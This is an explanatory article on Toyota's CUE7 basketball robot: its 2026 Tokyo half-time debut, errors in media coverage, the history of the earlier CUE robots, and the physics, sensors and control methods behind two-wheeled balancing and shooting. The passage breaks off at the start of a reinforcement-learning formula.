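# Toyota's CUE7 basketball robot and its free throw in Tokyo

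## What happened at the game in Tokyo

CUE7 is a basketball robot from Toyota Motor Corporation's Frontier Research Center, the seventh generation of a series that began in 2017. It stands a little under 2.2 m tall and has a roughly human outline, with a wheel on each foot. On 12 April 2026, at half-time of a professional game in Tokyo, it rolled across the court, dribbled a ball on the spot and made a free throw, an unopposed shot from a line about 4.2 m horizontally from the centre of the hoop. According to press reports, nobody steered it while it did this. It performed as a half-time show, with no opponent, and its shots had no bearing on the game.

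### The signing and the half-time show

The publicity started about two weeks earlier, on 26 March, when Alvark Tokyo, a team in Japan's professional B.League, took CUE7 on under a player agreement. The date comes from the fullest account of the debut, Seisanzai Japan's *Toyota unveils “CUE7,” latest AI basketball robot in Guinness World Record-holding series* (2026), an article in a metalworking trade publication. The club had listed a robot as a player before. Toyota's *The Development Diary of CUE, the AI Basketball Robot* (2019) opens with its writer checking a rumour on the Alvark website and finding CUE2, the second robot in the series, among the human players. None of the reports on CUE7 describes it taking part in a match, so the agreement was probably ceremonial.

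The robot, the arena and one of the two teams all came from Toyota companies. Toyota Alvark Tokyo Corporation is the company behind the team, Alvark. Toyota's *Launch of the TOKYO A-ARENA PROJECT* sets out a plan by that company, the carmaker and the property firm Toyota Fudosan to build an arena on the site of a former Toyota showroom. The project became Toyota Arena Tokyo, where Alvark played Shimane Susanoo Magic on 12 April.

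Fox News put the crowd at around 8,400. CUE7 began the show seated and stood up smoothly, one of the moments that Fox News said drew a reaction. Standing up is difficult for this robot because it rests on two wheels side by side, and once it leaves its seat it has to drive them to avoid tipping forwards or backwards.

It then moved across the court to greet the audience. Seisanzai Japan describes it leaning into its turns, much as a running player would. It then stopped and dribbled in place, with a wrist action that struck the reporter as close to a human player's. Tomohiro Nomi, who leads the development team, told Seisanzai Japan that CUE7 can so far only dribble and shoot from a stationary position. The team would like to explore dribbling on the run and catching passes.

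CUE7 took the free throw next. It lifted the ball from chest height, released it and followed through with its arms, and the ball went in on the first attempt. The robot then tried a three-pointer, which bounced off the rim. Under international rules, the three-point arc is up to 6.75 m from the basket, more than one and a half times the free-throw distance.

Seisanzai Japan reported two shots in the half-time show, one made and one missed. Ticong (2026), in *Toyota Unveils Basketball-Shooting Robot With Vision Tech*, described a robot at Toyota Arena Tokyo that shoots, resets and shoots again with near-identical precision, the ball often barely brushing the rim. That may describe a rehearsal or some other footage, but it does not match Seisanzai Japan's account of the show. NDTV's *Toyota's New Machine On Wheels Can Compete Against NBA Star Stephen Curry* claims precision that rivals professional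 players, which one successful free throw and one miss cannot support. *Toyota's New Basketball Robot CUE7 Unveiled* (2026), from the company's own outlet, Toyota Times, mentions only the thunderous applause in its written summary and does not give the result of either shot.

Toyota planned CUE7's second public appearance for 11 June at ROBOT TECHNOLOGY JAPAN 2026, an industrial robot exhibition in Aichi.

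### The basic ideas

CUE7 is a humanoid robot, meaning that it has roughly the layout of a human body, with a head, a trunk and two arms. Many humanoids walk, but CUE7 rolls on a self-balancing base with two wheels. The base keeps the robot upright by driving under its centre of mass, much as a person balances a broom on an open palm by moving the hand to wherever the broom is about to fall. CUE7 has to keep making small corrections even while it lines up a shot.

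A program called the controller makes those corrections by turning sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. If the body tips forward, the controller drives the wheels forward to keep it from falling, then reads the sensors again and issues a new command. The arms need the same kind of control loop to dribble a ball.

"Autonomous" here means that CUE7 uses its own sensors and programs to choose its movements, with no person steering it. People can still choose the task and start the run. Fox News and NDTV wrote that CUE7 made its free throw without any human input, which can only be true of the movement itself, since people planned the show. The electronics distributor リョーサン菱洋 (2026), or Ryosan Ryoyo, which supplied computing modules for the robot, similarly described Toyota's research as dribbling in which the robot judges for itself how to respond to its surroundings and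 to a ball that moves irregularly.

Engineers can write a controller's rules by hand, or they can use reinforcement learning, in which a program finds them by trial and error. The program tries an action and receives a numerical reward, and a training procedure adjusts the program to increase its reward. Toyota's *Work on Humanoid Robots and Reinforcement Learning*, an interview with two of the company's researchers, gives walking as an example. A legged test robot received a bonus for moving at close to a target speed and a penalty when a foot slipped. Training produces a policy, which is a program that maps what the robot senses to what it does.

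Learning by trial and error involves many falls, which would be too risky for a robot of this size. Toyota's researchers therefore used a computer simulation of the robot and its surroundings, running thousands of copies of their test robot at once. No simulation matches the world exactly. Simulated joint friction is slightly inaccurate, and real camera measurements of the ball's position arrive a little late and with some error. Roboticists call this difference the sim-to-real gap, and it can make a policy that works in simulation fail on the hardware. Toyota's researchers found it much harder to get the real robot to walk than to achieve stable walking in simulation.

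Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the robot to plan its movements a short way ahead. The controller carries out the first step of the plan, checks where the robot has ended up, and plans again. The robot doesn't have to learn from falls, but someone has to supply a good enough model. CUE7 uses both methods. According to Seisanzai Japan, model predictive control plans the basic paths of movement and reinforcement learning handles complex operations such as balance.

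Model predictive control updates the robot's plan as its situation changes. Fox News, in one of the more detailed English articles, wrongly describes it as engineers programming the robot's movements step by step. Fox News also reports that CUE7 learns from each miss and adjusts on the next attempt, and NDTV reports that it learns from mistakes in real time. Toyota's researchers describe a slower cycle in which the program learns in simulation and engineers test the result on a real robot. If it fails, the engineers form a hypothesis, change the training and run it again. The researchers' interview covers walking and dribbling but not shooting, so CUE7 may still make some adjustments between shots, though Fox News gives no source for this.

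### Errors in the coverage

The most common mistake about CUE7 is to credit it with records set by older robots. Carscoops credited it with 2,020 consecutive free throws, and the Russian motoring magazine За рулем, in *Toyota создала уникального робота, который может играть в баскетбол* (2026), credited it with a basket from 24.5 m. CUE3 made the 2,020 free throws in May 2019, according to a Toyota timeline (2024), and CUE6 made the long shot, from 24.55 m, in September 2024, according to Seisanzai Japan. Both outlets made the error in their opening summaries but correctly dated the records to 2019 and 2024 further down.

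Seisanzai Japan, which is careful on most points, wrongly describes the 2,020 free throws as a record for the most "in one minute", which would take about 34 shots a second. The record is for shots made in a row.

Several reports also go astray on what CUE7 did, or on what was new about it:

- Wheelfront wrote that the robot walked onto the court and picked up a basketball. It rolled. NDTV also has it retrieving a ball, but Seisanzai Japan's step-by-step account includes no such moment, and how the ball reached the robot's hands remains unclear.
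- Stuff wrote that CUE7 had not yet shown its skills on a packed court and that a German news programme had revealed it. The reveal took place at the Alvark game, in front of thousands of people. If "packed" means full of players, though, Stuff was right.
- AutoUA listed dribbling among the abilities that earlier versions lacked. Toyota's *Regarding the Frontier Research Center's Exhibition at World Robot Summit 2025 AICHI*, a page about an earlier CUE, mentions that the robot had already learned to pass and dribble. What changed with CUE7 is how it moves and how Toyota trains it.
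- Carscoops has volunteers running the project. Volunteers did start it in 2017, but Toyota's timeline has the company making it an official task in May 2018.

Reports give two different weights for the robot. Ticong took 74 kg from a post on X by Toyota's Frontier Research Center, and Seisanzai Japan printed the same number in June. In August, За рулем gave 78 kg, as did Beas (2026) in *Parece Pau Gasol, pero es un robot*, for a Spanish sports paper. A unit conversion error does not explain the difference, because the English-language reports give 163 lb, which is 74 kg, and 78 kg would be 172 lb. Toyota may have modified the robot after April, or one figure may include parts that the other leaves out, such as the battery. Neither August report explains its number. The 74 kg figure is better sourced for the robot at its debut because it comes from Toyota.

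Sources also differ on the previous robot's weight. The post on X gave it as 120 kg, while the World Robot Summit page lists the CUE on show there at 123 kg. By either figure, CUE7 is nearly 40 per cent lighter.

The disagreement about the robot's height matters less. NDTV gives 219 cm, while Carscoops and Humanoid.Guide's directory entry *CUE7* give 218 cm. The difference may come entirely from converting units. Almost all the English-language coverage also gives 7 feet 2 inches, which is 219 cm rounded to the nearest inch and converts back to 218 cm.

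Several outlets put CUE7's price at $150,000, but none names anyone at Toyota as the source. Carscoops says the robot "is estimated to cost" that much, and AutoUA attributes the estimate to unnamed Japanese media. Humanoid.Guide gives the figure as a list price, but marks the entry "Not Verified" and lists the robot's availability as "Prototype". Toyota does not sell CUE7, so there is no market price to check the figure against, and without a named source it should not be treated as fact.

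## How the earlier CUE robots learned to shoot

Toyota built six basketball robots before CUE7. The first threw from close range while standing on a box, and the sixth scored from the far end of the court. Toyota's *AI Basketball Robot CUE Achieves Second Guinness World Record* (2024) dates the project's start to 1 April 2017. The project began in the Toyota Engineering Society, a club of about 30,000 employees who study technology outside working hours. Some members, none of whom had built a robot, wanted to learn artificial intelligence from scratch for a society event.

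The idea for the robot came from a line in the comic *Slam Dunk*, whose hero, Hanamichi Sakuragi, asks whether 20,000 practice shots will be enough. According to Toyota's development diary, one of the volunteers quoted the line while they were discussing how much they would need to study. In Toyota's later exhibition notes, the discussion is about how much data an AI needs for training. The conversation led to a plan for a robot that would work out its own distance from the basket and never miss.

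### Standing up and throwing further

The first CUE was 190 cm tall and weighed 75 kg without its stand. It made 9 of 10 shots at one of the society's public events. According to CBS Sports' *Toyota-developed robot wins in a basketball shooting contest against humans*, it made 10 in a row in a contest against two people, who missed the sixth.

Vice, citing the newspaper Asahi Shimbun, reported that the developers had trained the AI program 200,000 times on shots of up to 12 feet (3.7 m), slightly closer than the free-throw line. Very few of those can have been real throws. In March 2018 the team still needed three minutes to prepare the robot for each shot. At that pace, 200,000 shots would take more than 400 days of non-stop throwing, and the project was less than a year old. The program may have trained in simulation or reused a much smaller set of recorded throws many times, but Toyota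 has not said which.

Guinness World Records first approached the team that month. The volunteers declined because the robot took three minutes between shots, too long to call them "consecutive", and because they doubted the robot would last.

The project was supposed to end with the society's event, but Alvark Tokyo invited CUE to perform at half-time on 28 March 2018. The audience liked it, and Toyota's management let the team continue for two years as part of their jobs. Nomi told Toyota's diarist that the volunteers had wanted to show colleagues what beginners could do, but that once the robot became their work, they wanted to build something amazing regardless of who had made it. The team bought its own parts and did not need management's approval for its decisions.

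CUE2 followed in November 2018. It was 204 cm tall, weighed 56 kg and stood on its own two feet. The engineers fitted smaller motors inside the body to get rid of the box, and raised the motors' output so the robot could shoot from outside the three-point line.

Accuracy then became harder, because a small error in the throw grows with distance. Nomi said that CUE2 would miss a three-pointer if its motion was off by a single degree. Simple geometry supports this. A ball thrown one degree to the side from the free-throw line arrives about 7 cm off centre, and one thrown from the three-point line arrives about 12 cm off centre. A centred ball has only about 10 cm of clearance on each side inside the hoop.

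A week before its debut, CUE2 could not make even free throws. Alvark lent the nine engineers half a court to practise, and Alex Kirk let them simulate his shooting form. At the show, the robot made two three-pointers in a row, then missed from further out. It still needed careful adjustment by hand. According to Toyota's second diary entry, each shot took a minute to prepare at around this time, and the robot could miss 30 times in a row when the adjustments were slightly wrong.

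### How CUE3 aimed, and what "assisted" meant

Toyota showed reporters the next robot, the 207 cm CUE3, on 1 April 2019. It made five of eight three-pointers, which its engineers called worse than usual, and slumped over after one miss because of a temporary power failure. Inquirer Technology's *Toyota robot can't slam dunk but shoots a mean 3-pointer* (2019) explains that sensors on the robot's torso located the basket in three dimensions, and a program then set the motors in its arm and knees to give the ball the right angle and speed. Oussama Khatib, who directs Stanford University's robotics lab, told the reporter that combining good perception with good control was difficult.

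Senda writes in *Robotic member of Japanese basketball team sets free throws record*, a Guinness World Records article, that the sensors were a camera and a radar, and that CUE3 moved its motors "based on AI learning". The learned part of the program therefore seems to have turned the basket's measured position into a throw. Toyota has not published the type of model or its training data.

The engineers had to make the whole machine repeatable as well as teach it where to throw. Toyota lists several errors that occur however accurately the robot measures its distance. The ball flies differently depending on how it sits in the hand and how it leaves it. The force of each throw shifts the robot slightly on the floor, and the electrical supply varies from one shot to the next.

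They had not fully managed this by CUE3's public debut on 10 April. In rehearsal the robot missed every shot from the centre line, about 12 m away, but it made the one it took during the show. American sports channels shared the clip, and Guinness World Records got in touch again.

This time the team accepted. CUE3 had been dropping its arm after each shot, so the engineers changed its motion to let it prepare for the next throw immediately. They also had it shoot 200 free throws to see how the motors and joints held up. The attempt took place on 17 May 2019 in Fuchu, in western Tokyo. Five baskets in a row would count as a record, but CUE3 could not try again after making five, so a miss on the sixth would have fixed the record at five. Once the attempt started, the team could not alter the robot or even check its shooting motion without a ball. Officials measured the ball pressure, the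 shooting distance and the basket, and found that dunks by Alvark's players had tilted the basket by 2 mm.

CUE3 made 2,020 free throws in a row in 6 hours and 35 minutes, about one every 12 seconds. The team chose to stop at that number in honour of the Tokyo 2020 Olympics, and partly because time was limited. According to Toyota Times' *Toyota's AI Basketball Robot CUE5* (2022), the human record is 5,221, set in 1996.

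The official Guinness World Records title is *Most consecutive basketball free throws by a humanoid robot (assisted)*. The assistance came from team members who, Senda reports, placed every ball in CUE3's hands and triggered every shot from a control desk. A careless placement could have caused a miss, so the engineers planned to change places every 50 throws. CUE3 threw the ball without help, but it could not pick one up or begin the next shot on its own.

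### Cutting the cables

The team first showed CUE4 in November 2019, and Nomi promised Alvark's fans that it would enter a three-point contest that season. According to Toyota, contestants take five shots from each of five positions within a minute. That allows 2.4 seconds a shot, even if moving between positions takes no time. Toyota said CUE3 usually took about 15 seconds a shot, including the time to calculate distance and angle. At that pace, it would have managed four shots in the minute.

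To move between positions, CUE4 had to work without the power and communication cables that had restricted its predecessors. The engineers developed a small, powerful motor for it and gave it a hand that could grasp a ball. A robot rocks after it throws, and if it shoots again too soon, it is still moving when it starts the next throw. Toyota says the team looked for a shooting motion that reduced the rocking and revised everything from the sensors and frame to the AI algorithms. CUE4 was 209 cm tall and weighed 91 kg.

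The day before the contest at the B.League All-Star Game in January 2020, CUE4 could not grip the ball or make a basket. In the contest, it made 11. Toyota's diary does not give the number of misses or the time taken, so the result cannot be compared with a human player's score. Still, CUE3 would have needed nearly three minutes to take 11 shots, even from one spot and with people handing it the balls.

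CUE5 appeared at the Tokyo Olympics in the summer of 2021, in exhibitions before games and at half-time. Toyota's *The Ever-Evolving AI Basketball Robot, CUE!* (2022) says that it demonstrated dribbling and a half-court shot. It missed at least one half-court shot, and some foreign media, aware of its reputation, reported the miss as a shock.

Dribbling required new hardware. The engineers freed the left hand's joints, which had been locked in earlier robots, and put cameras in the feet to measure the distance between palm and ball. Unlike a free throw, dribbling also requires the robot to respond to the ball after letting go of it. According to Toyota Times, each bounce differs slightly with the air pressure in the ball and the state of the floor, so the team trained CUE5 to detect the ball's position on each bounce and move its hand accordingly.

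### The shot from 24.55 m

CUE6 arrived in December 2022 with four wheels, two on each side. Its record shot is the best documented shot by any CUE robot because Toyota published an interview with three of its engineers, *CUE6 aims for a Guinness World Record(TM) with an ultra-long shot!*

The longest throw by any CUE had been 18 m, in 2021, and the team wanted to reach 24.5 m, roughly the distance from one basket to the other. Keinosuke Soda, a recent graduate who worked on the mechanical design, began by simulating the ball's flight in small time steps, including air drag and lift. The simulation showed that the ball had to leave the hand at 16.3 m/s instead of 13.8 m/s. This 18 per cent increase in speed takes about 40 per cent more energy.

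Some of that energy came from a spring in the elbow of the throwing arm. The spring compressed as the elbow bent and pushed back as it straightened, helping the motor swing the arm faster. This extended the throw to 23 m. The engineers also fitted a new motor driver, the unit that feeds current to the motor, and raised the maximum current to 100 amps. The motor then began to cut out mid-throw.

Masatoshi Tsujimura, who had previously designed car semiconductors, suspected an electrical fault that occurred only while the arm was moving fast. He devised a mount and wiring route so that an oscilloscope could record the signal during a throw. The recording showed that electrical noise from the driver was leaking into the signal line of the encoder, the sensor that measures the joint's angle. Rewiring that line fixed the fault, but the throw was still 1.5 m short.

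The last improvement came from software. CUE6 throws by moving each joint along a planned path set by four numbers. Ryota Suwa, who worked on control, used Bayesian optimization to find good values for them. The program tries a set of numbers, measures the result, and uses all the results so far to estimate which untried set is promising enough to try next. The method needs no equations linking the numbers to the throw, and it suits problems in which each trial is slow or expensive. Suwa also made the search account for how evenly the motors shared the load, so that it would not choose a fast throw that overworked one of them.

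The search reached a limit using only the legs and the right arm's shoulder, elbow and wrist. The engineers then considered whole-body motions and found that leaning back about 10 degrees at the waist made the ball faster. After they optimized the arm further, the ball left the hand at 16.4 m/s.

Guinness World Records' *Farthest basketball shot by a humanoid robot* dates the record attempt to 26 September 2024 and places it in Nagakute, near Nagoya. Newman (2024), in *Humanoid robot could be the future of basketball after sinking shot*, reports that the first shot hit the rim and bounced back. The second went in. From 24.55 m, a ball can stray by only about a quarter of a degree to either side and still drop cleanly through the hoop.

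Nomi told Newman that the AI had learned and thought of the most effective throwing style. Suwa describes a larger role for the engineers, who chose which joints the program could use and added the waist when the search stalled. Newman also writes that the robot corrects its posture, arm position and shot strength in real time. Toyota's engineers describe a more limited correction, in which the motors keep each joint on its path during the throw but the path doesn't change once the four numbers are set. Anything the robot learned from a miss would have to be applied to the next throw.

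### Why Nomi's team started again

By 2024 the team had a robot that could score from one end of the court to the other, but it was a poor basis for the rest of the game. After the Olympics, the engineers had made the All-Star Skills Challenge their goal. In that event, players dribble around obstacles, pass and shoot against the clock. Takayoshi Tsujimoto, who managed the control work, told Toyota Times that the robot would have to run about twice as fast as CUE5 and zigzag while dribbling. It could already pass as a separate action, but combining a pass smoothly with a dribble was much harder. CUE6 took part in January 2023, though Toyota's timeline does not include its result.

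CUE6's design made this kind of movement difficult. According to Seisanzai Japan, its four wheels steadied the shot but kept the robot from leaning into turns, so it had to slow down for corners. It also weighed around 120 kg, more than twice as much as CUE2. New motions were slow to develop, and three engineers had spent months on the long shot alone.

For CUE7, the team replaced the four-wheeled base with two wheels and brought in reinforcement learning. It kept model predictive control, which Seisanzai Japan says the earlier robots used, so Nomi's statement to Fox News that "we discarded everything we had built up and started again from scratch" is a slight exaggeration. Nomi called the result "a first step toward creating a true basketball robot". Because of these changes, CUE7 does not yet shoot quite as well as CUE6, which could make the three-pointer that CUE7 missed at its debut.

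## The body, sensors and computer

CUE7 is 46 kg lighter than CUE6 by Toyota's figures, but it is unusually tall even for this series. The CUE that Toyota exhibited in December 2025 stood 211 cm, 7 or 8 cm shorter than CUE7. Seisanzai Japan reports that smaller motors have lengthened the robot's operating time, and they presumably account for part of the weight reduction too. Toyota also simplified the structure and reduced the number of "axles" to save weight, according to Fox News.

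"Axles" is probably a mistranslation. The Japanese word 軸 (*jiku*) means both "axle" and "axis", and roboticists often count a robot's joints in axes. In its English interview about CUE6's long shot, Toyota calls the shoulder, elbow and wrist the three axes of the right arm. Fewer joints would also explain the lower weight better than fewer axles would. Every powered joint needs a motor, gears, an angle sensor, wiring and a motor driver, all of which other joints have to carry. Removing a joint from the wrist therefore also allows a smaller motor at the shoulder. The literal reading is still possible, since CUE7 has two wheels where CUE6 had four, but a pair of wheels and their axles would hardly weigh 46 kg.

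The lower weight helps the robot change speed, because the same force from the wheels accelerates a 74 kg robot 1.6 times as much as a 120 kg one.

Fox News also reports that the batteries derive from Toyota's racing technology, but doesn't give their type or capacity. Hybrid racing cars and throwing robots both need batteries that deliver a lot of power for their weight in short bursts. CUE6's motor driver could draw up to 100 amps during its record throw. A load like that lowers a battery's voltage. With an assumed internal resistance of 0.05 ohms, the drop would be 5 volts, and it would vary with the battery's charge and temperature. A battery with lower resistance would make throws more consistent.

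### Balancing on two wheels

Ticong, drawing on Toyota's post on X, calls the new base an "inverted two-wheel structure", as does NDTV. The phrase looks like a literal translation of 倒立二輪, a Japanese term for two-wheeled machines that balance as an inverted pendulum, a weight held above its pivot instead of hanging below it. The gap between CUE7's wheels keeps it from toppling sideways while it stands, but it has no support in front or behind.

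Suppose that the body tilts forward from the vertical by a small angle θ, in radians, while the wheels accelerate forward at a rate a. The tilt then follows this equation:

θ″ = (gθ − a) / l

Here θ″ is the angular acceleration of the tilt, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and l is the pendulum's effective length, which depends on how the robot's weight is distributed. This linearized form replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself, and the two are nearly equal up to about 20 degrees. The examples below assume that CUE7 behaves like a uniform pole 2.2 m tall, which has an effective length of about 1.5 m. The real robot will differ somewhat.

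If the wheels stay still, a is zero and only gθ/l remains. A bigger tilt then produces a bigger acceleration away from upright, which increases the tilt further. A robot that starts at rest with a tilt of 1 degree would lean 10 degrees after about 1.2 seconds. In a hanging pendulum, the gravity term has the opposite sign, so gravity pulls the weight back to the middle.

Accelerating the wheels forward makes the acceleration *a* positive, which counteracts gravity. An acceleration of 0.17 m/s² for each degree of tilt balances the gravity term, and the controller has to exceed that to bring the body back upright. It also has to respond to how fast the tilt is changing, or the body will swing past upright and keep rocking. CUE7 uses reinforcement learning to balance, but the same equation applies to any control program.

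The equation also explains why these machines must first roll backward to move forward from a standstill. When the robot stands upright, θ is zero and the equation reduces to θ″ = −a/l, so driving the wheels forward tips the body backward. The wheels therefore have to roll back a little to make the body lean forward before they drive forward. To keep accelerating at 1 m/s² without falling, the robot needs a steady forward lean of about 6 degrees. Reaching that lean very quickly would take a backward roll of about 15 cm. A slower start needs less because gravity helps tip the body. Swinging the arms or bending at the waist can reduce the roll further. To brake, the robot briefly speeds up its wheels to get them ahead of the body.

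As CUE7 stands up from a seat, its legs straighten and the effective length of the pendulum increases. A short pendulum falls faster than a long one, which is why a pencil is harder to balance on a fingertip than a broom. CUE7 therefore has the least time to correct its balance just as it leaves the seat.

The controller must measure a tilt to correct it. Toyota's reinforcement learning researchers describe two suitable kinds of sensor on their test robot, joint encoders and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which senses the body's orientation and motion. An IMU usually contains gyroscopes, which measure rotation quickly but drift over time, and accelerometers, which sense the direction of gravity but can't separate it from the robot's own acceleration. Software combines their readings. Press descriptions of CUE7 don't mention an IMU, but the robot must have one or an equivalent.

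NDTV says that the two-wheeled base makes a fall less likely during rapid movements. This is plausible in turns, where leaning helps, but CUE7 can no longer stand with its motors off. CUE3 slumped when its power failed in front of reporters in 2019. CUE7 would probably fall within about two seconds of a similar failure.

### What a throw does to the balance

A robot that pushes a ball forward also pushes itself backward. A rough calculation gives the size of this backward push, using assumed values for everything except the robot's weight and approximate height.

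Ignoring air resistance, a 0.6 kg ball released 2.3 m above the floor at 7 m/s, 50 degrees above the horizontal, would reach the hoop from the free-throw line. Its horizontal speed is 4.5 m/s, so its horizontal momentum is 2.7 kg·m/s. At the release height, this gives the ball an angular momentum of 6.2 kg·m²/s about the wheels, and the body receives the same amount in the opposite direction. If the body is treated as a uniform 74 kg pole 2.2 m tall, its moment of inertia, or resistance to turning, is about 119 kg·m² about its foot. Dividing the angular momentum by the moment of inertia gives 0.052 radians per second, so the body starts to pitch backward at about 3 degrees per second.

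This calculation treats the wheels as a fixed hinge during the throw and leaves out the ball's upward momentum. Including that momentum would reduce the result slightly if the hand is in front of the wheels. If CUE7 weighs 78 kg, as Beas reported in August, the rate falls by about 5 per cent.

On this base, a rotation of three degrees per second would grow to a lean of 7 or 8 degrees within a second if the wheels did nothing. The correction is small if made promptly. Rolling backward at about 8 cm/s would cancel the rotation, and the robot would then have to stop.

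The arms may disturb the robot's balance more than the ball does. If the moving parts of the arms weigh 6 kg and travel at an average of 3 m/s, again assumed figures, they carry about four times the ball's momentum. The body gets that momentum back when the arms stop, but the ball leaves before then. CUE7 therefore has to balance against its largest disturbance just when it most needs to be steady.

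CUE6 did not have this problem. A distance of 50 cm between its front and rear wheels would fit the 63 cm "shoe size" in Toyota's specifications for the CUE on show in December 2025. At that distance, its weight would resist tipping backward with a torque of nearly 300 N·m. In the same free throw, spread over 0.3 seconds, the ball would apply about 20 N·m. The frame might flex and rock, but the wheels would stay on the floor without any correction.

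### Leaning into a turn

CUE7's base has the advantage when the robot moves around the court. A robot going round a curve of radius r at speed v accelerates towards the centre at v²/r. The floor has to supply that sideways force through the wheels, at the bottom of a tall body, so an upright robot tends to topple outward. If it leans inward by the right angle, the combined push from the floor passes through its centre of mass and the tendency disappears. That angle satisfies:

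tan(lean) = v² / (gr)

On a curve of 2 m radius, the robot leans about 12 degrees at an assumed speed of 2 m/s. At 3 m/s it leans about 25 degrees, because the tangent of the angle grows with the square of the speed. The angle does not depend on mass, so CUE7's lighter build does not change it. The lighter build does reduce the grip the wheels need at 2 m/s, from 240 N at CUE6's weight to about 150 N.

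Unlike a bicycle, CUE7 doesn't have to match this angle exactly, because it has a wheel on each side and the space between them gives it some margin for error. It presumably leans by bending the inner leg more than the outer one. An upright robot would have to rely on the wheel spacing alone. With wheels 40 cm apart and a centre of mass 1.1 m up, such a robot would lift its inner wheel at about 1.9 m/s on the 2 m curve. A player dribbling round obstacles against the clock would want to go faster than that, and CUE6 could not lean.

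### Measuring the distance to the hoop

CUE7 has a stereo camera in its head and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, in its torso. Reports differ on what each sensor does. Fox News says the lidar detects the surroundings and the camera works out the distance and angle of the shot, while NDTV says the camera detects the hoop and the lidar measures precise distances. Both may be partly right, since the two sensors have different weaknesses.

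A stereo camera has two lenses a fixed distance apart, so an object appears in a slightly different place in each image. The shift between the two images is the disparity, and it shrinks as the object moves away. If B is the distance between the lenses, f the focal length in pixels and d the disparity in pixels, the distance Z to the object is:

Z = fB / d

A small error in the disparity, δd, then produces a distance error of about Z² × δd / (fB), so doubling the distance quadruples the error. For example, the lenses might be 12 cm apart, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a disparity error of a quarter of a pixel.

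| Object | Distance | Error in distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ball near the robot | 1 m | 0.2 cm |
| Hoop from the free-throw line | 4.2 m | 4 cm |
| Hoop from the three-point line | 6.75 m | 9 cm |
| Hoop at CUE6's record distance | 24.55 m | 126 cm |

With these figures, stereo alone would be just about accurate enough for a free throw. The ball in the recoil example comes down at about 40 degrees, so it can be roughly 4 cm short or long without touching the rim. Averaging many images would reduce random errors but not a constant one, such as that caused by a lens shifted by a hard knock.

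The camera is much better at measuring direction. From the free-throw line, an error of one pixel would shift the hoop's estimated position sideways by less than half a centimetre.

Many lidars time a laser pulse on its way to an object and back. From the free-throw line, the round trip takes about 28 billionths of a second. The timing error stays roughly the same at any range, provided enough light returns, so the distance error does not grow with the square of the distance, as it does with stereo cameras. Lidars for mobile robots are typically accurate to a few centimetres, which is not much better than stereo at the free-throw line but would be clearly better at three-point range and beyond.

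The hoop is a poor lidar target. Its rim is about 2 cm thick, and beams spaced one degree apart would be 7 cm apart when they reached it. Professional backboards are transparent, so much of the light passes through them. A lidar in the torso might work better by measuring larger objects, such as the padded stand that supports the basket. The program could then calculate the hoop's position from the known layout of the court. This would fit Fox News's description of a sensor for the surroundings. The lidar could also measure where the robot has rolled to, which was unnecessary for CUE3 because it shot from one place.

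Both sensors move with the body. If the torso pitches by one degree and the program does not allow for it, an object at the free-throw line seems to move up or down by 7 cm. The robot therefore needs its tilt measurement to aim as well as to stay upright.

### The onboard computer

On 6 October 2026 the distributor リョーサン菱洋 announced that it had supplied NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin Industrial module for CUE7. The module puts a processor, a graphics chip and memory on a board roughly 10 cm by 9 cm. The graphics chip can do the many parallel calculations that neural networks need to recognise objects in images. NVIDIA builds this industrial version to withstand vibration and heat. Toyota also took two products from Connect Tech, the AGX202 and the JCB002. Connect Tech makes boards that connect Jetson modules to power supplies, cameras and other equipment, and these two products probably do the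 same.

According to the distributor, Toyota chose the hardware because it was small and light and could recognise the ball and the surroundings accurately in real time. Toyota wanted to run its own recognition and control programs quickly on the robot itself. A larger computer beside the court could calculate more, but it would have to receive camera images and send back commands over a wireless link in an arena full of phones. Delay matters for a robot like this one because an uncorrected fall, in the pendulum example, grows by nearly 30 per cent every tenth of a second once it is under way.

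The announcement gives no processing speeds or response times. It came almost six months after the debut and does not say when Toyota installed the module, so the robot may have used a different computer in April.

### Mobility before accuracy

Seisanzai Japan attributes CUE7's slightly weaker shooting to Toyota's decision to favour mobility, which is physically plausible. A self-balancing robot is always moving slightly, and the ball picks up that motion. If the body is rocking at 1 degree per second when the hand releases the ball 2.3 m up, the ball gains or loses about 4 cm/s of forward speed. Over a free throw's flight of just under a second, that makes it land almost 4 cm long or short, which is nearly the whole margin for a clean shot. A lean of 1 degree at release moves the hand by another 4 cm.

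Lower weight also makes the recoil worse. For two robots of the same shape, the same throw would turn a 74 kg body 1.6 times as fast as a 120 kg one.

A controller can compensate for recoil that is the same on every throw, for example by leaning the body slightly forward beforehand, but rocking that varies from throw to throw is harder to remove. Neither Toyota nor Seisanzai Japan gives shooting percentages for the two robots, so it is unknown how much accuracy CUE7 has lost. Some of the loss may be due to how new CUE7 is, since Toyota's engineers worked on CUE6's record shot for about eleven months before the robot made it. Better software could restore some of CUE7's accuracy without new hardware, but CUE6 would have needed a new base to lean into a turn.

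## How learning and planning share control

CUE7's software has to choose a route across the court while keeping a tall body upright on two wheels. Ticong, citing Toyota's post on X, reported that the controller combines model predictive control and reinforcement learning. Both methods search for commands that lead to good results over time, but model predictive control does most of its calculation while the robot moves, and reinforcement learning does most of it in advance.

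### Model predictive control

Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the two methods, describe model predictive control as an optimization problem that the controller solves afresh at each time step. Let x stand for the robot's state, such as its position, speed and tilt, and u for a command to the motors. The controller looks n steps ahead and searches for the sequence of commands u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁ with the lowest total cost:

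minimise Σ c(xₖ, uₖ) + V(xₙ), summing over k = 0 to n − 1

The sequence must satisfy three conditions:

- x₀ = the robot's current state
- xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ)
- h(xₖ, uₖ) ≥ 0

Here c is the cost of each step, which might grow with the distance from the target and with motor effort. V estimates the costs after the plan ends. The function f is the model, which predicts the next state from the current state and command, and h expresses limits, such as a maximum speed or tilt.

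Once the solver finds a sequence of commands, the controller sends only the first, u₀, to the motors. It then measures the new state and solves the problem again. The robot never carries out the rest of the sequence, but the solver needs it to work out where the first command leads.

For a robot like CUE7, f could include the pendulum equation for its balance, with time steps of perhaps a twentieth of a second. Given a target ahead of the robot, the solver would find the small backward roll needed first. This roll initially takes the robot away from its target, so a very short plan would leave it out unless V assigned value to the forward lean. Longer plans take more computing, which usually limits their length.

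### Reinforcement learning

A policy, written π(u | x), gives the probability of trying each command u when the robot is in state x. It is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, w. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Residual MPC*, a study of a small walking humanoid, use the standard definition of what training should maximise:

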